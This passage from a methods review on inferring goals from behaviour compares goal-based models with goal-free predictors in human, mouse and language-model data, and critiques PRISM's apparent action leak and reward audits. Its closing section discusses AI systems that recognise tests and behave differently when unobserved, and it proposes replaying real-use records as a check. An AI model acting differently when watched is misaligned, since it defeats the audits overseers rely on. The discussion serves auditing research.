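Someone who studies the largest gaps will usually find a story that fits them, especially when there are many ways to group the decisions. The Moral Machine data allow more than 11,000 combinations of three basic features. If an observer tries 200 groupings and each has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, about ten will look significant even if the goal models are right. A grouping chosen for its large gap will also tend to have a smaller gap in new data.

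One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. In the betting test, splitting the money between 200 groupings raises the likelihood ratio required for any one of them from 20 to 4,000. Reaching 4,000 takes 8.3 nats of evidence, or about ten lamp-on decisions at 0.81 nats each. This remedy works only if the observer lists the groupings before seeing the data.

Fresh data make the correction unnecessary. The observer can search the old data freely, write down one prediction, and test it on decisions not used in the search. An average of about four lamp-on decisions is then enough for a likelihood ratio of 20. If the observer controls the lamp, they can get these without waiting for 400 decisions.

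The automated study by Binz and colleagues lacks this step. Its participants weren't in Centaur's training data, but Qwen3-32B used their choices to revise the simple models, and the reported AIC was calculated from those same choices. AIC adjusts for the number of parameters in a model but not for the number of versions tried, so the best of 30 runs would probably do worse on new people.

Newer systems handle this better. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) have a language model write 200 candidate models per run, then test the best one on participants whose data weren't used to select it. Their program also rejects candidates that use data they shouldn't have. For example, it scrambles the later part of a participant's record and checks that the prediction for the current choice stays the same. Without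 such checks, an automated search could close a gap by writing a model that reads the answer from the data.

The system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) collects new data in every round to compare two rival theories. It designs experiments for which the theories predict different results, recruits people online to take part, and rewrites the theory that does worse. It doesn't use an unconstrained predictor, so it can't measure how much predictable behavior both theories miss.

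In one run, people chose between products with graded ratings, and two theories had the same average squared error of 0.018. Under one theory, each extra point matters less as a rating gets higher, and under the other, people care only whether a rating reaches some threshold. The researchers preferred diminishing returns because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split for 54 percent of product pairs, compared with 20 percent for diminishing returns.

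They then tested diminishing returns in a preregistered study with new participants. When one product led 1 to 0 on one rating and the other led 5 to 4 on another, people chose the one that led 1 to 0 58 percent of the time. Raising all the ratings reduced the preference for one of the products from 77.4 to 74.5 percent, a difference that was barely significant in a one-sided test.

The new data rule out the simpler theories that Jagadish and colleagues compared, but their planned comparisons left out the threshold theory. With a threshold of 1, the threshold theory also predicts the low-end advantage, since 1 passes and 0 fails, while 4 and 5 both pass. The persistent preference at high ratings may count against that threshold, because all those ratings would pass and people should be indifferent between them. A direct comparison would have to allow the threshold to differ from person to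 person.

New data can therefore confirm a pattern without identifying its cause. At the fork, a reflex and a new reward close the gap equally well, no matter how many new decisions the agent makes there. Telling them apart requires a changed environment, such as the crossed corridors.

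## Does adding goals close the gap? Evidence from mice

An observer can also look for missing goals by inferring one goal from the behavior, then two, then three, until another goal no longer improves prediction on held-out data. Three research groups have done this with recordings of the same ten mice, and their models predict better with two or three goals than with one. But the rewards in the later models are flexible enough to reproduce habits, and none of the studies tested a goal-free predictor on the same trajectories.

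### Ten mice in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave ten thirsty mice free access to a dark maze for seven hours. The maze was a branching tree of corridors with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in all. At one dead end, a port gave a drop of water and then shut off for 90 seconds. The mice could return to their cages at any time, but the cages had food but no water. Another ten mice had water in their cages and got none in the maze.

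After about ten drinks, the thirsty mice could usually walk from the entrance to the water port without a wrong turn. Yet for 84 percent of their time in the maze, they were not on a direct path to the water or the exit. Rosenberg and colleagues call all of this time exploration.

### From one goal to several

A single fixed reward can't easily explain a mouse that walks to the port, drinks and goes home. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, therefore let the reward change smoothly over time:

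reward of node s at time t = w₁(t) · m₁(s) + w₂(t) · m₂(s) + …

In the DIRL model, each map m gives every node a fixed value, and the weights w drift gradually. The researchers fitted the model to trips by the thirsty mice. Held-out prediction began to level off at two maps, one peaking at the water port and the other at home. A third map repeated the water map. No exploration map appeared, probably because the researchers had used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trips.

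In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) instead assume that a mouse has one intention at a time and switches abruptly, with fixed probabilities. Their model, HIQL, predicted the mice's behavior better than DIRL did, and they took this as a sign that motives change in steps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because HIQL's rewards can depend on the action as well as the location, while DIRL's depend only on the location. In a simulated grid, HIQL predicted better even when both models had a single goal and so couldn't switch.

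*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer recordings, 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. In its model, SWIRL, the chance of switching goals depends on where the mouse is, and the reward for a node can depend on the node before it. Both changes improved held-out prediction. They suit this task because the port gives one drink and then nothing for 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk has a reason to leave.

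*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents the newest model, PRISM. Its small recurrent network calculates the probability of each intention from the trajectory so far, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how much history matters.

| Model | How the goal changes | Goals chosen | Reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Smoothly | 2 | Held-out score began to level off |
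| HIQL | Abruptly, with fixed probabilities | 2 | Best score after a penalty for extra parameters |
| SWIRL | Abruptly, depending on location | 3 | A fourth goal split exploration into two similar maps |
| PRISM | As a recurrent network determines | 3 | Gains slowed from four goals, and three allowed a comparison with SWIRL |

The DIRL and HIQL studies show their held-out scores only in charts and used much shorter trips than SWIRL's trajectories, so their scores aren't comparable with the later ones. Sheng and colleagues used SWIRL's 238 trajectories and report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 nats per step for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL, with three goals in each model.

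Better predictions don't guarantee that a model has found the right goals. Ke and colleagues also simulated an agent that alternated between two goals, getting water and going home. Every version of SWIRL predicted the agent's behavior better than a model with a single fixed reward did, but only the full version recovered the two rewards accurately.

### Does PRISM's network receive the answer?

PRISM's lead of 0.08 nats may not be real. Sheng and colleagues state that in the maze experiment, the network's input at each step is the current node and the current action, which is the action the model is supposed to predict.

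The paper doesn't give a formula for the held-out score, but the model's equations suggest this one:

score = log Σ fₖ(s, a) · πₖ(a|s)

The sum is over intentions, where πₖ is the policy for intention k and fₖ is the weight the network gives that intention. Suppose one intention goes left with probability 0.9, another goes right with probability 0.9, and the agent flips a fair coin. A predictor that doesn't see the action can average at best log 0.5, or −0.693. But a network that receives the action as input can put all its weight on whichever intention makes that action more likely, and score log 0.9, or −0.105. The probabilities assigned to left and right then add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

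The network can gain more in this way when it has more intentions. If K policies divide the possible actions into K equally likely groups, each policy can multiply the probabilities in its own group by K. The network identifies the right group from the action, so the score rises by ln K without any improvement in prediction.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people steering a robot arm, with the arm's movements sorted into 32 actions. The gains there are very close to ln K:

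| Intentions (K) | Score, mice | Score, robot arm | Robot arm's gain over one intention | ln K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 | 1.092 | 1.099 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 | 1.356 | 1.386 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 | 1.553 | 1.609 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 | 1.698 | 1.792 |

Real changes of intention could also raise the score, but they would be very unlikely to follow this curve so closely. The robot scores therefore look heavily inflated.

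The inflation is harder to judge for the mice, whose gains are far below ln K. Training in that experiment penalized abrupt changes in the intention probabilities, which makes it harder for the network to pick a new intention to match each action. A version that used a transformer instead of the recurrent network also received the action, yet it scored −0.871, no better than a single intention. Sheng and colleagues say that a variant whose switching depends only on earlier inputs reached a comparable log-likelihood in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

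SWIRL doesn't have this problem because it predicts each step using only earlier steps. Even a modest leak could account for PRISM's lead of 0.08 nats, so the two scores don't show which model better predicts the mice's behavior.

The table also shows that PRISM's score for the mice keeps rising after four intentions, though Sheng and colleagues describe it as leveling off there. The third intention adds 0.114 nats, the fourth 0.059, the fifth 0.041 and the sixth 0.024. Ke and colleagues report that SWIRL's score plateaus beyond four.

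### Rewards that can copy habits

A plateau would be more informative if the rewards were restricted, but HIQL and PRISM allow a separate reward for every action at every node. As Zhu and colleagues explain, their method fits a policy to how often the animal takes each action in each situation, then solves for rewards that produce that policy, which is the log π problem again. With one intention, such a model is a lookup table of action frequencies, so PRISM's score of −0.871 is roughly what behavioral cloning would score if it used only the current node.

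Each added intention gives PRISM another lookup table, and its recurrent network can switch between tables in response to almost any pattern in the mouse's history. PRISM is therefore close to an unconstrained predictor itself.

SWIRL's rewards in the maze depend only on locations, but each move from a node always leads to the same next node, so a reward for each pair of successive nodes amounts to a reward for each move. These rewards can copy any turning habit that depends on the current node. Rewards for runs of three or four nodes can also copy habits that depend on one or two earlier nodes. Ke and colleagues found that these longer histories further improved held-out prediction. They suggest that mice rely on a longer memory because they don't know the whole maze, but the extra history may just have let the model copy more of the mice's turning habits.

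A plateau therefore shows only that this kind of model has stopped improving, not that the list of goals is complete.

### What goal-free models score

Of the four studies of added goals, only Ke and colleagues' included a goal-free model that learns from behavior, and they scored it on different data. In that experiment, mice wandered around an empty arena, and each step of a trajectory was one of nine behaviors, such as grooming or sniffing. The goal-free model was an autoregressive hidden Markov model, which switches between hidden modes and predicts the next behavior from the current mode and behavior. All four versions of SWIRL beat both this model and a variant in which switching depends on the current behavior. The predictive gap was therefore negative, but its exact size isn't known because the comparison appears only in a chart.

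Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps explain behavior. But the rewards in this experiment cover every pair of current and next behaviors, so they can produce the same predictions as the goal-free model's tables. SWIRL's advantage more likely comes from how the models were fitted. The single-reward model's score of −2.206 also suggests fitting problems. If that score is an average per step, the model did slightly worse than guessing at random among nine behaviors, which scores −2.197, while a model with a reward for every pair should have done much better.

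The best goal-free benchmark for the labyrinth comes from the original study. Rosenberg and colleagues fitted a Markov model to 80 percent of a mouse's trajectory, then tested how well it predicted each turn in the rest from the last few nodes. While the thirsty mice were exploring, the model's loss at T-junctions was 1.216 bits (0.843 nats), compared with 1.099 nats for guessing at random among three directions.

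This figure isn't directly comparable with SWIRL's and PRISM's scores, which also cover direct runs and dead ends, where the mouse can only turn back. Including dead ends would lower the Markov model's loss to roughly 0.71 nats per step. Rosenberg and colleagues say that mice typically made 450 turning decisions while surveying half of the dead ends, and their efficiency figures imply about 83 visits to dead ends in that time. About one step in six would then start at a dead end and add nothing to the loss. Including direct runs to the port and the exit might lower it further.

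That is close to SWIRL's loss of 0.73. The estimate is too crude to show which model predicts better, especially because the Markov model was fitted to each mouse separately and SWIRL to all ten together. But it gives no reason to think that the goal models predict these mice better than a simple model without goals. Scoring a sequence model without goals on the same 238 trajectories would test this directly.

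### Are the goals water, home and exploration?

Most of the evidence that water and home are goals comes from the inferred rewards and the mice's behavior rather than the prediction scores. SWIRL had no information about where the water port or the exit was, yet one of its reward maps peaks at the port and another peaks at the central junction on the way out. Stretches of behavior that it assigned to the water goal usually ended with a visit to the port. When Ashwood and colleagues fitted DIRL to the mice that had water in their cages, the inferred reward at the port was about the same as at an average node.

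Once four mice knew the way to the water, Rosenberg and colleagues also rotated the maze by 180 degrees, so that any scent trail or other mark on it would lead to the wrong dead end. Three of the four went to the correct port first. Thirsty mice also learned direct routes to the port from many parts of the maze, as one would expect if they wanted to reach the port and weren't just repeating a sequence of turns. There is similar evidence that home is a goal. On their first return, most mice took a direct path out, usually starting from a dead end, and often by a different route from the one they had taken in.

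PRISM's three maps resemble SWIRL's, but this is weak confirmation because Sheng and colleagues chose three goals partly to match SWIRL. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) compared inferred rewards with three idealized ones: a reward only at the port, one only at home, and a small uniform reward for exploring. The correlation was only about 0.4. They also used SWIRL's method to divide up the behavior, so their maps aren't independent evidence either. A sharper test would limit the goal-based model to the idealized rewards and measure how much better a flexible predictor does.

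Exploration is the most doubtful of the three goals. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that mice find it rewarding to patrol their surroundings, but they also found that a few turning habits explain most of what exploring mice do. Mice tend to keep going forward, to alternate left and right turns, and to leave a straight corridor at a junction. A simulated walker that had only these habits, and needed to remember only its last move, searched the maze about 87 percent as efficiently as the mice, compared with 60 percent for a random walker.

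Turning habits can look like a preference for certain places. The mice that had water in their cages visited the outermost dead ends 2.2 times as often as the innermost ones, and simulated walkers with the same turning habits visited them 1.97 times as often. A goal model could fit this pattern by giving the outer dead ends a higher reward, even though the walkers have no preference for any location.

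A maze with loops could help separate the two explanations, because a mouse's usual turns could keep leading it back to places it had just visited. A mouse that wanted to survey its surroundings should then start turning differently, while one that was only following its habits would keep circling.

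## What changes when the agent is a trained AI system?

An observer can restart an exact copy of a trained AI system on the same input a thousand times, then change one detail and run it again. Data are therefore plentiful, and rare situations are as easy to study as common ones. Nobody could repeat a test this exactly with a mouse, because its thirst and memories would differ each time it returned to the junction. Many AI systems also calculate a probability for each possible action before choosing one, and anyone who runs the network can read those probabilities.

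### Calculating the misfit directly

With people and mice, the observer needs an unconstrained predictor because the agent's true policy π is unknown. If the observer can read an AI system's probabilities, those probabilities are the perfect predictor, and the gap equals the goal model's misfit, KL(π, g). The observer can calculate this exactly for each situation and average over whichever situations matter. At the fork with the lamp, two readings, one with the lamp on and one with it off, give the exact gap of 0.193 nats per decision. Someone who could only watch the agent would need about 300,000 decisions to reduce the standard error to 0.001. The observer should still fit the goal model on some situations and score it on others, because a reward function with many parameters can overfit.

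This follows from the definition of the gap. MacDermott and colleagues calculate their measure similarly, from a known policy, and add that an average over recorded trajectories can replace the policy. Studies of language models have mostly used sampled choices.

The observer has to sample if a company provides only a system's answers, or if the system writes out its reasoning first. In the second case, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the system might have written. But the observer can ask the same question many times. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) put all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios to a language model ten times each. By the d/(2n) formula, a table of the answer frequencies would have about 0.05 nats more loss per choice than a perfect predictor, and 100 repeats would reduce the excess to 0.005. The observer needs a trained predictor only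 when they have only samples and the situations rarely repeat, as in the logs of a system they can't run.

### Every quirk counts

A perfect predictor also captures behavior that has nothing to do with goals. Suppose a language model is indifferent between two outcomes but picks whichever is listed first 80 percent of the time. A goal model that considers only the outcomes gives each a probability of 0.5, so its misfit is 0.193 nats, the same as at the fork.

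With people, the observer raises the predictor's capacity until the gap levels off. With an AI system, they start at the ceiling and have to work down. For choices between pairs of outcomes, the logic of the gap suggests these steps:

| Model | What can affect its prediction |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of listed values | Only the listed values |
| Separate utility for each outcome | Anything about either outcome |
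| Separate probability for each pair | Also how the two outcomes compare or interact |
| The system's own probabilities | Also the order, the wording and the rest of the prompt |

A missing value would show up as an improvement from the first row to the second, inconsistent preferences as an improvement from the second to the third, and quirks of presentation as an improvement from the third to the fourth. The separation isn't perfect, because a system might react to a particular word in the description of an outcome, and a separate utility for that outcome would include the reaction.

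### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, worked on the second row. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a habit of picking the first option looks like indifference. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average:

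P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. The fitted utilities predicted test choices more accurately for larger language models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

These results show that the choices follow a fairly consistent ranking. They can't show whether a list of values is complete, because each outcome has its own utility, which already includes the effect of any value that bears on that outcome. A goal-free model would assign a separate probability to each pair of outcomes, and comparing the two models would detect only inconsistency in the choices.

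A test for missing values needs a more restrictive formula. Mazeika and colleagues use one when they assume that the utility of N units of something, such as lives saved in a given country, is a · ln N + b. They drop an item from that analysis if the formula fits it poorly. Someone looking for a missing value would examine those items first.

Mazeika and colleagues also measure fit by accuracy. They count a prediction as correct if the language model favors the outcome with the higher utility. As with the slot machines, this measure ignores how far off the predicted probabilities are.

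Even utilities that fit a model's choices well may not predict its behavior on other kinds of tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven language models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. The researchers then gave the same models writing and translation tasks, described the tasks as a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't know about the offers preferred work for a high-ranked outcome to work for a low-ranked one only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

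The tasks did leave room for improvement, since work done after an instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. So the ranking fits one kind of behavior well but seems to have no effect on another. However, when winning would fund something clearly harmful, the work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a learned response to harmful requests rather than an effect of the fitted utilities.

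### Models of planning and learning

Other researchers fix the goal and study how a language model pursues it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row against each other. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used another language model to extract a search tree of the moves and replies each player considered. They compared several ways of using this tree to predict the player's move.

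The "full-tree" and "myopic" versions both assume that the player wants to win. The full-tree version evaluates the positions at the ends of the tree and works backward, while the myopic version evaluates only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic version predicted better for each of the 13 language models with enough data. Where the two disagreed, the myopic version alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version alone 512 times. An observer who assumed full planning would therefore find a predictive gap even though no goal was missing from the model.

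Chen and colleagues checked this with an experiment that nobody could run on people. They deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and had the models choose again. When they removed everything about the chosen move, the decision changed 32 to 60 percent of the time. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed 2.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made little further difference.

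The baseline without a search tree still scores positions by how close they are to winning, so it isn't goal-free. Researchers could easily get a goal-free comparison by giving the same language model the same board a hundred times and counting how often it chooses each move. In the study of human four-in-a-row players, most positions occurred only once, so the researchers had to train a large network instead.

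The observer also has to decide whether the system's written reasoning is part of the situation or part of the action. If it is part of the situation, it nearly determines the move, so the noise floor is close to zero. If the situation is only the board, the same system looks much noisier. Either way, the goal-based model and the unconstrained predictor should get the same input.

The published comparison closest to a predictive gap uses rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) recorded 90,000 choices by each of four language models playing against simple bots. They predicted the choices with a recurrent network, a model from economics that learns from payoffs, and short programs that the AI system AlphaEvolve wrote to fit the data. They scored them all by cross-validation.

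The programs predicted people and every language model better than the economic model did. They matched the recurrent network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted. For those three systems, an observer relying on the network would have underestimated how much the economic model misses, even with 90,000 choices. Replaying the same game history many times would give a better reference.

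The simplest programs that predicted well still learn the value of each move from the points it earns, so the economic model doesn't seem to be missing a goal. These programs add a record of the opponent's habits, which is more detailed for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 than for people, and most also add a tendency to repeat moves.

Many other studies report how well a decision model fits but don't compare it with a goal-free baseline. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), the same decision model has a test loss of 0.541 for one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.657 for people and 1.059 for one version of GPT-OSS-20B. The training losses are almost identical to the test losses, so overfitting doesn't explain the poor fit to GPT-OSS-20B. But we can't tell from these figures whether GPT-OSS-20B chooses more randomly or follows a pattern that the decision model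 doesn't capture. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) compares two accounts of how language models settle on shared conventions, and finds that expectations about partners predict choices better than past payoffs do. This improves the account of how the agents learn but doesn't change the goal it assigns to them.

Adding a motive to a model can also improve its fit for the wrong reason. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted models of risky choice with and without a role for feelings. On one data set, the version with feelings fit better even though the language model had no access to its earlier ratings of its feelings. The researchers concluded that the extra term was acting only as a flexible curve.

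### Inferring a reward from written answers

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a reward function from the text that a language model writes. They trained copies of seven models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward. For each prompt, they paired a continuation of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from the trained copy with one from the original. They then looked for a reward that ranks the trained copy's text higher. This reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text.

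Their audit has three stages. The first produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best guess. The second updates this distribution over five rounds of data and flags texts for which the reward is uncertain. In the third, they train the original model on the inferred reward and check whether toxicity falls as it does with the true reward.

The reward ranked 75.2 percent of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3 percent for one with 8 billion. In a second experiment, on helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 percent. Training on the reward from the later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Training on the reward from the first round led the model to write broken fragments that avoided toxic words.

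None of the three stages compares the reward with a predictor that has no reward structure, so they don't show how much of the remaining 23 to 28 percent is noise. Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing distribution in the second stage as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, and say that a widening one would be a sign that the reward model is wrong. But with their logistic choice rule, if the fitting has converged, new pairs can only narrow the distribution, even if they contradict each other. A reward function that lacks an important feature would therefore pass this check. The third stage is more demanding, but a reward could omit one of the model's goals and still reduce toxicity.

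Judging by the accuracy figures, the reward seems to capture more than whether a text is toxic. On a set of high-risk prompts, the original models wrote toxic text 12 to 26 percent of the time. Even if the trained copies never did, a yes-or-no toxicity test would identify their text in at most about 63 percent of similar pairs. It would be right in the 26 percent where the original's text is toxic and, by guessing, in half of the rest. The reward must also depend on finer differences, which could be degrees of toxicity or incidental changes in style.

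### Adding the missing comparison

Nobody seems to have added a reward-free predictor to this kind of audit, but it would be simple. The observer sets aside some prompts for testing and fits two models to the rest, using the same text features. For answers x and y to prompt p, they are:

goal model: log-odds of choosing x = R(x) − R(y)

predictor: log-odds of choosing x = F(p, x, y)

The unconstrained predictor F(x, y) can be any function that reverses its sign when x and y are swapped. The gap is its advantage over the goal-based model in held-out log-likelihood. It would be better to have one system choose between two answers, shown in both orders, than to pair texts from two systems. With paired texts, the predictor could gain an advantage by recognizing each system's punctuation.

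The more flexible R is, the less this gap can reveal. If R can give every answer any score, a missing goal disappears into the scores. The only remaining restriction is that the log-odds must add up:

log-odds(x over z) = log-odds(x over y) + log-odds(y over z)

A system that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each 80 percent of the time, breaks this rule. The best-fitting scores are then equal, and the gap is 0.193 nats. If the system instead prefers x to z 80 percent of the time, the inconsistency is milder. The rule requires that preference to be 94 percent, and the gap is about 0.017 nats. Neither gap would indicate a goal that R left out. To look for such a goal, the observer has to limit R to named qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, and measure how much a less restricted reward improves the predictions.

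### When the action is a long text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. The observer can still calculate the exact probability of any one text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The goal model is harder to work with because it has to spread its probability over all possible texts.

Comparing the system with the version it was trained from avoids this. Bou and colleagues trained their copies to earn reward while penalizing departures from the original. If λ is the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the original model's policy, the best possible policy is

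π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( R(x) / λ )

For two answers to the same prompt, the unknown constant cancels:

log [ π(x) / π₀(x) ] − log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] = ( R(x) − R(y) ) / λ

The observer can compute the left side from the two networks and compare it with a listed reward on the right. Habits that both networks share, such as their grammar, cancel out. Suppose the original network writes x and y equally often and the listed reward rates them equally, but the trained copy writes x four times as often as y. The misfit for this pair is 0.193 nats.

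Training rarely reaches the best possible policy, so even the true reward won't fit the system's behavior perfectly. The log π problem also returns if the observer puts no constraints on R, since R = λ · log(π/π₀) always fits perfectly.

The observer also has to choose which outcomes can count as goals. The gap includes differences in length or tone if only toxicity counts, but it includes nothing if the exact wording counts. It is probably better to look for a missing goal in a choice with few options and clear consequences, such as whether to carry out or refuse a request, than in the wording of an essay.

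### Has anyone tested the alarm on a trained network?

No study found so far trains a network to pursue a known goal, leaves that goal off the observer's list of candidate goals, and checks whether the predictive gap reveals the omission.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* asks a related question. Its authors, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, generate some policies at random and others by drawing a random reward and finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is how much more likely the second method is to produce it than the first:

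G(π) = P(π | drawn by reward) / P(π | drawn at random)

They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. In 10,000 small random environments, the classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy ever stays in the same state. Policies that pursue a reward do this less often.

They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems. One version learned from a single random token in each text, as a rough analogy to an agent that is rarely rewarded, and another learned from every token. A classifier that used the networks' internal activations could tell such versions apart on a different set of math problems. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace, but the experiment doesn't compare goal-based and goal-free predictions of the model's behavior.

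A reliable classifier of this kind could help interpret the gap. It learns from random rewards rather than the observer's list of goals, so it could still score a system with an unlisted goal as goal-directed. A high score together with a large gap would then favor a missing goal over a quirk as the explanation. The language-model experiment differs too much from this use to show whether it would work.

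### When the system recognizes a test

Researchers can rerun a system as often as they like, but mostly in situations they have set up themselves. Recent language models often identify these situations as possible tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods for inferring rewards usually assume that the agent's behavior doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. A system that behaves differently in tests violates this assumption.

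Suppose the lamp at the fork is always off during tests but sometimes on outside them. In every test, the agent goes right 80 percent of the time, and the listed goal predicts this perfectly. The gap remains zero even if the observer reruns the test a million times or reads the agent's probabilities directly, because the lamp is off in both cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a broader version of this problem. Observed behavior can fit several sets of beliefs about the world, and those beliefs can lead to different actions in a new situation.

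Disguising the test may help a little. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly when the questions followed long stretches of software engineering work. But a sudden question about which of two outcomes it prefers may still look like a test.

Records of real use offer a better check. The observer can give the network a recorded conversation up to the point of a decision and read its probabilities. If the input is identical, the network computes the same probabilities as it did the first time, so it can't treat the replay as a test unless it also treated the original as one. This check covers only situations that have already occurred, so it may miss a goal that would matter only in a rare opportunity. If the observer edits a record to create that opportunity, the system may notice that the situation looks artificial.
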